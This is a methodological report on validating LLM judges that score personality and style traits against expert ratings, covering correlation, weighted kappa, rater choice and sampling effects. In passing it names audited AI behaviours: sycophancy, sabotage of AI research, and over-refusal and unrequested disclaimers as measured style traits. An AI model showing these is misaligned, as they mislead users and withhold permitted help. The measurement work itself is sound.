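# Validating an LLM judge of personality and style traits against human expert ratings

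## What a trait judge does and what validating it means

An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text by following a rubric, a written description of what to look for and what each score means. A trait judge scores how strongly a text shows a trait of personality or style, such as extraversion, warmth or deference. Validating a trait judge means having people, usually experts, rate the same texts and comparing their scores with the judge's, one trait at a time. This report uses "judge" only for the model and calls the people raters.

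### One judgement from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how outgoing an assistant sounds, and asks it how it would spend a free Saturday in a city it has just moved to. The assistant answers: "I'd start at the farmers' market and get talking to the stallholders, because they always know what's on. Then I'd text the two people I've met at work and see if they want lunch. By evening I'd be happy at home with a book."

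The researcher passes the question and the response to the judge, along with a rubric. This one is a shortened and reworded form of the rubric that Feng, Zhao and colleagues published in *PERSONA* (2026):

> Outgoing means sociable, talkative and assertive, and drawn to company and group activities. How outgoing is this response? Reply with one number.
>
> 1 = clearly not outgoing
> 2 = mostly not outgoing
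> 3 = mixed or unclear
> 4 = mostly outgoing
> 5 = clearly outgoing

The judge gives the response a 4. Three experts in personality psychology read the same response and rubric, without seeing the judge's score or each other's, and give it 4, 3 and 4. The expert who gave the 3 marked it down for the evening alone. The expert mean is 11/3, or about 3.67, so the judge's score is a third of a point too high.

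That is very little evidence about the judge, because a judge that replied 4 to everything would have done equally well here. The researcher needs many responses, some outgoing and some withdrawn, to see whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'. Feng and colleagues used 200 responses for their check.

A trait judge's score describes how a text comes across to readers. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses its judge to estimate the Big Five traits that a reader perceives in a model's utterances, and makes no claim about the model's "true" personality. Expert ratings suit this aim because the experts are readers too. Agreement between the judge and the experts would not show whether the model has a personality in any deeper sense.

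### Which traits

Most work on personality starts from the Big Five model. According to *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents*, some psychologists arrived at it by studying the words that different languages have for describing people, and others by using factor analysis to group the questions in personality questionnaires that people tend to answer alike. The traits are called "big" because each one covers a number of narrower traits. *Personality traits and motivational patterns of social media use* defines the five roughly as follows. Extraversion is a disposition to be sociable, active, assertive and cheerful. Agreeableness is the extent to which someone seeks harmony and cooperation with others. Conscientiousness shows in self-control, planning, and keeping to goals and rules. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, sadness and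 emotional instability. Openness to experience involves creativity and originality.

A judge can score either end of a trait. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, "outgoing" is the high end of extraversion and "solitary" is the low end, with its own definition and scores.

Some differences between assistants don't clearly fit a vocabulary made for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models. The answers yielded five style traits. Verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help. Guardedness covers caution and the refusal of ambiguous requests. A deferential model stays within the request and withholds its own judgement. A bold model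 is original, confident and opinionated. Responsiveness, the broadest trait, covers adapting, structuring answers and engaging, and is close to what people mean by a good assistant.

### Who uses the scores, and why people cannot supply them all

Researchers can use a trait judge to check whether they have changed a model's personality. Feng and colleagues steer a model by adding a vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activations while it writes. Their evidence that the "outgoing" vector works is a judge's trait scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 45.4. Adding the vector raised the score to 85.0 at strength 1 and 97.7 at strength 2, and subtracting it lowered the score to 23.2. These scores are evidence that the vector works only if the judge measures how outgoing the writing is and not, for example, how many exclamation marks it contains.

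Other researchers compare models, as Contreras did with 100 responses from each of the 25. Auditors of AI systems also use judges, mostly to check for traits they hope not to find. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates test scenarios for a behaviour such as sycophancy. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Petri, a related tool, also uses a judge to score transcripts. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research.

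Human ratings alone would be too slow for most of this. In the steering experiment, ten trait poles, twenty test questions and four steering strengths make 800 responses, even if the model answers each question only once. Three experts spending two minutes on each response would need 80 hours in total, and they would have to start again whenever the researchers changed the method. Expert ratings are also expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for labelling by an expert oncologist. Personality experts presumably charge less, but their fees would still add up over that many hours.

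Unell and colleagues also point out that people use judges to reduce the need for human ratings, yet checking whether a judge is any good requires human ratings. The usual solution is to have people rate a sample and let the judge score everything. In Contreras's study, three judge models scored the full set of 2,500 responses (each skipping those from its own developer's models), while 151 human raters scored 300. This approach assumes that what the sample shows about the judge also holds for the responses that no person read.

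### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than noise from the raters. Suppose the experts' ratings of "outgoing" have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.7 comes from differences between the responses and 0.3 from raters who are strict, lenient or inattentive. The reliability is then 0.7. Researchers usually estimate it with the intraclass correlation, a family of coefficients calculated from these variances.

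Validity is the degree to which a score measures the intended trait. A judge that rated how outgoing a writer is by counting exclamation marks would always give the same text the same score, so it would be perfectly consistent. But it would be a poor measure of the trait, because some outgoing people use few exclamation marks.

Contreras's questionnaire is a real example of the same gap. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of one scale move together, was very high for the models' answers, at least 0.93 for all five traits. But the models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. High consistency is therefore no evidence of validity, and the same applies to a judge that gives the same scores each time.

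### Association and agreement

Two sets of scores are associated when they rise and fall together. They agree when they also have the same values. The standard measure of association is the Pearson correlation, which expresses how closely the points lie along a straight line when one plots the judge's scores against the experts'. With x for the expert means, y for the judge's scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

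r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. A judge might score every response exactly one point too high.

| Response | Expert mean | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 |

The averages are 2.5 and 3.5. In both columns, the scores differ from their average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The products in the numerator sum to 5, and each sum of squares in the denominator is also 5, so r = 5/√(5 × 5) = 1. The correlation is perfect even though the judge and the experts never give a response the same score.

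The Spearman correlation uses only the order. One ranks the responses by each set of scores and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties there is a shortcut, where d is the difference between a response's two ranks and n is the number of responses:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

In the table every d is 0, so ρ is also 1. If the judge had swapped A and B, their differences would be 1 and −1, Σd² would be 2, and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ties are common on a 5-point scale. Tied responses share the average of their ranks, and ties require the full Pearson calculation on the ranks.

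Pearson and Spearman correlations differ when a judge gets the order of the responses right but the spacing wrong. If a judge on a scale from 0 to 100 gave the four responses 10, 12, 15 and 95, Spearman would still be 1, but Pearson would drop to 0.80.

Neither coefficient detects a constant offset between judge and human scores. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to validating judges by correlation alone. For the same reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports the correlations together with the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between judge and human scores. In the table, that error is one point.

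The offset matters little when the goal is only to find which of two responses is more outgoing, but it matters in an audit that counts scores of 7 and above, because a judge that scores one point too high would count every response that should have scored 6.

Offsets occur in practice, and they aren't always constant. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge and human raters scored the quality of the same pieces of work, which participants had produced with the help of different models. For work done with GPT models, the judge's average was 3.85 and the raters' was 3.52. For work done with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge was lenient to both, but about twice as lenient to the GPT work, so the gap between the two families was 0.29 by its scores and 0.12 by the human ones. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) scored traits in how people behave when they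 work with an AI system. On a small sample, the Spearman correlations between judge and raters were generally higher than weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance, which suggests that they agreed more on the order of the cases than on the scores.

### What a validation has to find out

Validating a trait judge requires checking whether the experts agree with each other, whether the judge agrees with them on each trait, whether its score for a trait reflects that trait and no other, and whether another judge would give the same result.

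Validation starts with measuring how well the human raters agree with each other, because the judge's agreement with them has to be read against that figure. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), a judge built on GPT-4o rated how strongly responses expressed particular values. Its scores had a correlation of 0.748 with those of human raters, and the correlation between one human rater and another was 0.760, so the judge agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other. If the correlation between raters had been 0.95, the same 0.748 would count against the judge.

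An average over traits can hide weak agreement with human raters on one of them. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) tested several judges that rated how well clinicians talk to patients. The best correlation any judge reached with the mean human rating was 0.774 for the overall score and 0.799 for the dimension called Empower, but only 0.598 for the dimension called Explicit.

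A judge can also agree with the experts for the wrong reason. If the outgoing responses in the sample are also longer and more fluent, a judge that rewards length or fluency will correlate with the experts on "outgoing". *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) shows one way to check for this. Fifteen raters scored the quality of analogies in 90 texts, and the judge scored the same texts for analogy quality, fluency and obedience to instructions. The human ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy scores as with its other two scores, as expected if the judge measures analogy quality. However, the judge's analogy scores could still reflect some other quality that nobody scored.

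Agreement with human ratings also depends on the judge model. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and tested 11 judge models on them. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Gupta and colleagues suspect that both models had an advantage, because the judge's prompt had been refined on their mistakes. A validation therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt. A judge may also favour text from its own model family, so *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) used Google's Gemini to label an OpenAI model's responses as introvert or extrovert.

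### How close judges come to experts

Medicine, where validation against experts is common, gives a rough idea of how closely LLM judges match expert ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the correlations between judge and expert scores in 13 of them, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. Ten were Pearson correlations and three were Spearman, so they are not strictly comparable, and the tasks varied from clinical summaries to psychological safety. The low values were concentrated in open-ended counselling and in clinical texts scored on several dimensions at once. Counselling is arguably the closest of these tasks to judging personality and style, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with expert scores at only 0.483 when it rated counselling responses on five subjective aspects of safety.

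A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on what counts as a match. In one study that Li and colleagues discuss, a judge's agreement rate was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

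## Choosing the human standard: experts, crowd workers or self-reports

Researchers can compare a judge's scores with ratings from experts, ratings from crowd workers, or the writers' own answers to a personality questionnaire. Crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, can rate the same texts as experts for less money. Questionnaires are a common standard in research on inferring personality from text, but they measure something different from what a trait judge scores.

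### The trait in a text and the trait in its author

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant who told an interviewer about a very social week, full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. A language model that read the interview rated the participant's extraversion 4.5 out of 5, while the participant's own questionnaire answers gave a score of 2.0. Although 4.5 is a bad prediction of the questionnaire score, it may be about right as a description of how the interview comes across, since a stranger reading it would probably also think the speaker outgoing. The study compared the models only with questionnaires, so its results can't show whether human readers would have agreed with the model.

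Self-ratings and ratings by others both reflect more than personality. *How Reliable Are Personality Judgments by Political Experts?* (Joly and Hofmans, 2023) describes a self-rating as a mixture of personality and self-image. A rating by someone else mixes personality with how the person comes across, which depends partly on stereotypes and on the impression the person is trying to make. Each kind of rating can hold information that the other lacks. When Heimann, Ingold and colleagues used personality ratings to predict job performance, observers' ratings of agreeableness and openness improved on predictions from questionnaires alone, and questionnaire scores for conscientiousness improved on predictions from observers' ratings alone.

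A judge can therefore do well on one target and badly on the other, even with the same text. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about how they had behaved in particular situations, with three questions for each Big Five trait. Three trained raters scored every answer from 1 to 5, using descriptions of the behaviour that belongs at each level. A judge built on Llama 3.1 used the same descriptions. Its scores had an average correlation with the raters' of 0.68 for the students and 0.73 for the working adults. The raters' scores, however, had much lower correlations with the participants' questionnaires:

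| Trait | Students | Working adults |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | about 0 |
| Emotional stability | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A judge that reproduced the raters' scores exactly would be perfect by the rater standard but nearly useless by the questionnaire standard, because its correlations with the questionnaires would be the same as the raters'. Those correlations were low partly because the answers gave readers little to go on, averaging 48 words per question, against 166 in an earlier set of spoken interviews. Sylvara and colleagues cite the Realistic Accuracy Model, a theory of personality judgement which holds that an observer can judge a trait accurately only if relevant behaviour is visible and the observer notices and uses it. A short answer may not show any relevant behaviour, and a more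 skilled judge could not make up for that.

For most texts written by models, the standard has to come from readers. A model can fill in a questionnaire, but in Contreras's study the answers had almost no relation to how people rated the models' behaviour. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers fully meet none of them. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, also reject self-report for models, because of biases and models' prior knowledge of the tests, and use other models as observers instead. If a prompt tells a model to play an introvert, the researcher knows which trait the text was supposed to express, but the model may have followed the instruction badly.

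### Why studies that use self-reports disagree

The literature on inferring people's personality is still worth reading before one builds a judge, because its results, which vary widely, are often quoted as evidence for or against LLM judges in general. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports at least as well as ratings by other people usually do, and their average matched best.

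Zhu and colleagues found hardly any match when they gave four models 518 of the 555 interviews they had collected. The same group reused these interviews in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), and a prompted model did no better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people and found moderate correlations. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used texts from an assessment centre, where employers observe candidates doing simulated work tasks. The 363 participants held brief group discussions online, and a model inferred their traits from the transcripts.

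| Study | Text | Standard | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Streams of thought, video diaries | Self-report scales | Similar to or above self–other agreement |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Interviews about recent events and stress | 10-item questionnaire | −0.18 to 0.27 for single items |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026, prompted model | The same interviews | The same questionnaire | −0.09 to 0.16 |
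| Matšenas and colleagues | Chats with questions aimed at each trait | 50-item questionnaire | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| *From Tasks to Traits* | Brief group discussions | Trait tests | 0.07 to 0.20 |

The studies differ most in their texts. Matšenas and colleagues wrote four questions to elicit each trait. One asks whether, after an exhausting day, the participant would rather be alone or call a friend, which is almost a questionnaire item. In the two studies by Zhu's group, the interviews were about the previous day and about stressful or positive events, and the participants included firefighters and people with multiple sclerosis. Someone's account of a house fire may contain little evidence of how tidy or talkative they usually are.

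In the 2025 study, the researchers also removed punctuation and common "stop words" before giving the text to the models. The standard English list they used includes "I", "do" and "not", so "I do not enjoy parties" would have become "enjoy parties". This can't fully explain the near-zero correlations, because the 2026 study left the transcripts in conversational form and its correlations were still close to zero.

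The prompt matters too. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2026), an earlier version of the second study, the model was prompted for "the speaker's Big Five personality traits". A trait judge instead uses a rubric to score how outgoing a response is, and for the participant with the busy week, the correct scores for the speaker and the response may differ. *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* compared model scores with both human ratings and self-reports for 521 people. In job interviews, prompting the model to look for relevant behaviour brought its scores closer to the human ratings than a simple prompt did, but it made little difference when people told their life stories.

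Training on questionnaire scores made a much larger difference than prompting. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews, paired with the participants' scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but slightly negative for openness. So the interviews seem to contain information about the questionnaire scores that a prompted model misses. Some of that information may have little to do with personality, because the participants came from five separate studies of quite different groups, and a model could learn to recognise the group and predict its typical score. This kind of training would be a mistake for a trait judge anyway, because it rewards the model for guessing facts about the author that no reader could see in the text.

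The questionnaires also vary in quality. The one in the interview studies has only two items per trait, and its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. This much noise lowers the correlation with any judge, even a good one. Matšenas and colleagues used ten items per trait but had only 33 participants. Their lowest correlation, 0.38 for agreeableness, has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to strong.

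*From Tasks to Traits* has a control that the other studies in the table lack. Trained raters, four per transcript, read 100 of the transcripts the model scored and inferred the same traits. For most traits, their ratings had lower correlations with the tests than the model's scores did, although the study presents this only as a descriptive difference. This makes it more likely that the model's low correlations, 0.07 to 0.20, reflect how little a brief discussion reveals about the traits the tests measure rather than a failure of the model. A correlation with self-reports always depends on both how well the judge reads the text and how much the text reveals, and only human readers of the same text can separate the two.

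### Experts and crowd workers

The next choice is which readers to use. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowd workers and LLM judges on the same material. It studied empathy as a style of communication, which Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) describes as a set of learnable patterns in how people speak. Empathy in this sense is an expressed quality, like warmth in an assistant's response.

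The study used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own rating scheme, and the schemes have 3, 3, 9 and 6 questions, or "sub-components", for a total of 21. For example, one question covers how far the supporter encouraged the other person to elaborate, and another covers how far the supporter dismissed their emotions. Each expert answered every question for the 50 conversations it applied to, giving 50 × 21 = 1,050 ratings. The three experts, who also co-wrote the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Three LLMs also rated everything, but the main comparison uses only Gemini 2.5 Pro because the three models' ratings were fairly similar. Most of the 2,844 crowd ratings came from the people who had made the datasets.

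#### Weighted kappa

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement one would expect by chance. They used squared weights, so a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one. In that form:

κw = 1 − D(observed) / D(chance)

D(observed) is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same response. D(chance) is the average squared difference between every score in the first set and every score in the second, whether or not they belong to the same response. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

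In the earlier table, the expert means for four responses were 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gave 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each pair differs by one point, so D(observed) = 1. There are 16 ways to pair an expert score with a judge score, and their squared differences sum to 56, so D(chance) = 56/16 = 3.5. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71, while the Pearson correlation for the same scores was 1. Unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, would be −0.23, meaning less agreement than expected by chance.

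Kappa also detects the judge that scores everything 4. Against the same four expert scores, D(observed) is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3.5 and D(chance) is also 3.5, so kappa is 0.

Kappa values have conventional labels, such as "moderate" for 0.4 to 0.6, but Kumar and colleagues consider them arbitrary and use the agreement between experts as the benchmark instead. They also show why F1, a classification score that treats a near miss like any other error, is a poor substitute for kappa. Exact matches are harder on a scale with more points, and the experts' mean F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on the scheme with a 3-point scale but 32.0 on the one with a 7-point scale. Yet their mean weighted kappa was higher on the 7-point scheme, at 0.60 against 0.46.

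#### What the comparison found

The table gives medians over all 21 sub-components and a few individual results. Each expert–expert value is the median over the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare the judge or the crowd with the median of the three experts' ratings.

| Sub-component | Expert–expert | Experts–judge | Experts–crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
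| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| **Median of all 21** | **0.58** | **0.60** | **0.33** |

(The discussion section of the preprint gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the median of the 21 published values is 0.33.)

The experts agreed most when the text contained something they could point to, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less when they had to decide whether a supporter had understood. The judge mostly followed the same pattern. Across the sub-components, expert–expert kappas correlated at 0.67 with expert–judge kappas, but only at 0.17 with expert–crowd kappas. Dismissing emotions is a serious exception. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49, but the judge agreed with them at only 0.17, a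 weakness that the median of 0.60 does not show. Anyone who used this judge to look for dismissive replies from a companion chatbot would be relying on its weakest score.

We also can't conclude from 0.60 against 0.58 that the judge is as good as an expert. The 0.58 is the agreement between one expert and another, and both are noisy. The 0.60 is the agreement between the judge and the median of three experts, which is less noisy and so easier to agree with. A fairer test would compare the judge with each expert individually, or each expert with the other two combined. The judge also had help from its prompt, which included three example conversations from each dataset with the experts' scores.

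Crowd workers' ratings were compared with the same less noisy standard and still matched it poorly. On 18 of the 21 sub-components, crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts. This upward bias lowers weighted kappa even when crowd workers put the conversations in the same order as the experts, so we can't tell from the median of 0.33 how much of the gap is due to leniency and how much to a different idea of empathy. Individual cases suggest that both contribute. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, and the others took it as validating, as encouraging elaboration, and as demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations in that dataset that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts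 ever disagreed in that way.

The crowd workers for one dataset had up to an hour of training with feedback, but they still didn't match the experts, even on whether a response explores the other person's feelings. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings can cancel their individual errors, but it can't remove a leniency they share.

In one dataset, the people who had received the support also rated it, and the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine sub-components, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the recipients' and the crowd's ratings, which would make them agree without any shared insight. Ordinary users are still the right people to ask if the researcher wants to know whether ordinary users will feel cared for. Experts are the better standard when the rubric defines a trait in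 terms that take some knowledge to apply, as most rubrics based on personality research do.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) is the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Its abstract has the same conclusions in the same words. The kappas given here are from the 2025 preprint.

### Who counts as an expert

Expertise does not guarantee reliable ratings. In April 2018, Joly and Hofmans asked 11 Belgian journalists and academics who specialised in American politics to rate Donald Trump's personality on a 60-item questionnaire, and seven did so. These raters had an unusual amount of public behaviour to draw on and no vote in American elections. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.71 for agreeableness, 0.53 for extraversion, 0.47 for openness and neuroticism, and 0.31 for conscientiousness. Of these, only agreeableness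 passes 0.667, which Krippendorff suggested as the lowest acceptable value.

One of the four who did not take part declined because they were not a psychologist, which was arguably a good reason. The seven who did take part knew a great deal about American politics, but their work did not require them to tell conscientiousness from, say, low neuroticism. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using experts in the wrong subject than against using experts in general. Their task was also harder than the one experts would face in validating a trait judge, because they rated one man from memory and whatever coverage they had seen, whereas experts in a validation all read the same short texts.

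The human standard can also depend on the expert's seniority. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist, a junior doctor and an LLM judge rated answers to patients' questions about their eyes. For empathy, the weighted kappa was 0.80 between the judge and the senior doctor, 0.74 between the judge and the junior doctor, and 0.65 between the two doctors. The senior doctor gave lower empathy scores than the junior doctor or the judge, so a validation with only one doctor would have judged the LLM's leniency differently depending on which doctor took part. Medical training also doesn't make either doctor an authority on empathy.

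To rate a trait such as warmth or extraversion well, a person needs to know how the trait is defined and have practice rating it in text. A personality psychologist who works only with questionnaires may know the definition but lack the practice. Practice with the specific rubric can make up for much of a rater's missing expertise. Sylvara and colleagues' raters learned the trait definitions and practised with the scale, and the average of their three ratings had a reliability of about 0.85, although they had also discussed their larger disagreements and could change their scores.

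The same quality can also be easy to rate in one study and hard in another. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed poorly on "Interpretations", but in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* it was the empathy dimension with the highest agreement between human raters and the LLM (intraclass correlation 0.75). The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that poor agreement can come from the instructions and the material as much as from the raters. In communication research, coders usually practise on a detailed scheme until they reach a minimum level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues skipped this step so that experts and crowd workers would have the same simple questions, and they regard their experts' agreement as a lower bound on what trained experts could achieve.

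## Selecting the responses and collecting blind ratings

After choosing the raters, the researcher decides which responses they will read. This choice can affect the correlation between the judge's and the experts' ratings as much as the quality of the judge does. The same judge and experts can produce a correlation below 0.3 in one sample and above 0.8 in another, only because the responses in the second sample differ more from each other.

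### Four ways to choose the responses

The simplest choice is to draw at random from the responses that the judge will later score. Because the sample resembles the full set, the judge's correlation, average error and offset on it all estimate how the judge will do in actual use. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* used a random subsample, and its judge's correlation with the mean of three raters was 0.575 for image generation but only 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. However, random draws work badly for rare traits. If 3% of an assistant's responses are dismissive, a sample of 100 will contain about three of them, and the experts will spend nearly all their time rating responses that aren't dismissive.

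To make sure that both high and low scores appear, the researcher can group the responses into strata by judge score and draw some from each. Contreras chose the 300 responses for human rating this way, stratifying by model family, the trait the prompt was meant to bring out, and whether the judges' score fell in the bottom, middle or top third. He warns that the agreement between people and judges on this subset comes from a deliberately wide range of scores. His sampling probably widened the range only modestly, since each third holds about a third of the responses anyway. When high scores are rare, drawing equal numbers from each point of the scale would widen the range much more.

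Weighting the responses can undo the widening. Suppose 90% of all responses score 1 to 3 and 10% score 4 or 5, and the experts rate 50 from each group. Each low-scoring response then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each high-scoring one a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in every sum that goes into the correlation. If the judge wrongly scores some dismissive responses 1, they fall in the larger group, where a small sample may miss them all, and weights can't correct for that.

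Researchers who can control how strongly a model expresses a trait can collect responses at several strengths. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) did this by steering. Two people scored 120 responses produced at different steering strengths, 30 for each of four "personas". They used the judge's scale from 0 to 1 and its descriptions of the scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows the Pearson correlations.

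| Persona | Judge and rater 1 | Judge and rater 2 | Rater 1 and rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Indian culture | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Frustrated | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Anyone can see whether a response contains Chinese characters. Frustration is a matter of tone, which makes it the closest of the four to a personality trait, and both the judge and the raters did worst on it. On refusal the two raters agreed almost perfectly and the judge still fell well short, so human inconsistency can't be the explanation. (The study also reports that all scores were within one point of each other, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they could hardly have been further apart.)

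This design provides responses in the middle of the scale. It also allows a further check, since the judge's and the experts' scores should both rise with the steering strength. Feng and colleagues also use it, with 200 responses across four steering levels. However, steering changes more than the trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering at the Source* that strong steering makes text incoherent. The incoherent responses often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially when the model was meant to be passionate, humorous or sycophantic. A judge that counted capital letters might seem quite accurate on such a sample but fail on ordinary responses.

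The fourth option is to show raters only clear extremes. This makes the judge look most accurate, partly because a wide spread in any sample makes a judge look more accurate.

### How the spread of responses changes a correlation

The judge's correlation with the expert ratings rises when the responses differ more from one another, even if the judge's errors stay the same size.

Let r be the correlation in ordinary responses. Let u be the standard deviation of the expert means in the chosen sample, divided by their standard deviation in ordinary responses. Assume that the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the expert means, with equal scatter along the whole line. If the judge's scores on ordinary responses have a variance of 1, then r² of it comes from the line and 1 − r² from the scatter. Stretching the range by a factor of u multiplies the variance from the line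 by u² and leaves the scatter alone. The new correlation is therefore

r′ = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²) = ru / √[1 + r²(u² − 1)]

With r = 0.50 and a doubled spread (u = 2), this is 1/√1.75, or about 0.76. The table gives other cases.

| Ordinary responses | Half the spread | Double the spread | Triple the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

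The judge is equally good in every column. A correlation of 0.76 from a sample picked for variety and one of 0.50 from a random draw may come from the same judge, so a validation should report the standard deviation of the scores in both the sample and the full set. A reader can then convert one correlation into the other. For example, r = 0.76 and u = 0.5 give 0.50, where u is the full set's standard deviation divided by the sample's. If the researcher selected the sample by judge score, u is the ratio for the judge's scores instead. The conversion is approximate because real judges may make larger errors in some parts of the scale than in others.

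The opposite problem, restriction of range, arises when nearly all responses score high, as they often do for warmth in assistants. Suppose a judge's warmth ratings correlate at 0.70 with the mean expert ratings on varied texts, where those means have a standard deviation of 1.0. On an assistant's ordinary responses, the standard deviation might be only 0.4. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.28/√0.588, or about 0.37.

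*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge's scores with the mean scores of 16 experts. On "actionability", both the judge and the experts gave scores near the top of the scale, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The study attributes this to the restricted range, which is plausible, but the result leaves open whether the judge would recognise advice that nobody could act on. The study also reports that the judge was within one point of the experts' mean in most cases, but when scores are near the ceiling, so would a judge that always answers 5. Adding responses written or steered to be low on the trait, and reporting their results separately, would show whether the judge can recognise them. If the judge will only be used on responses near the ceiling, the low correlation is the relevant result, because it describes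 how well the judge can rank such responses.

### Pairs from opposite ends of the scale

Two 2026 studies of persona vectors (directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy) used GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly a text expresses a trait, from 0 to 100. Both studies checked this judge only on pairs of very different responses.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, paired responses that the judge had scored under 20 with responses it had scored over 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and another on 173 of 190, both 91%. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 87% and 86%.

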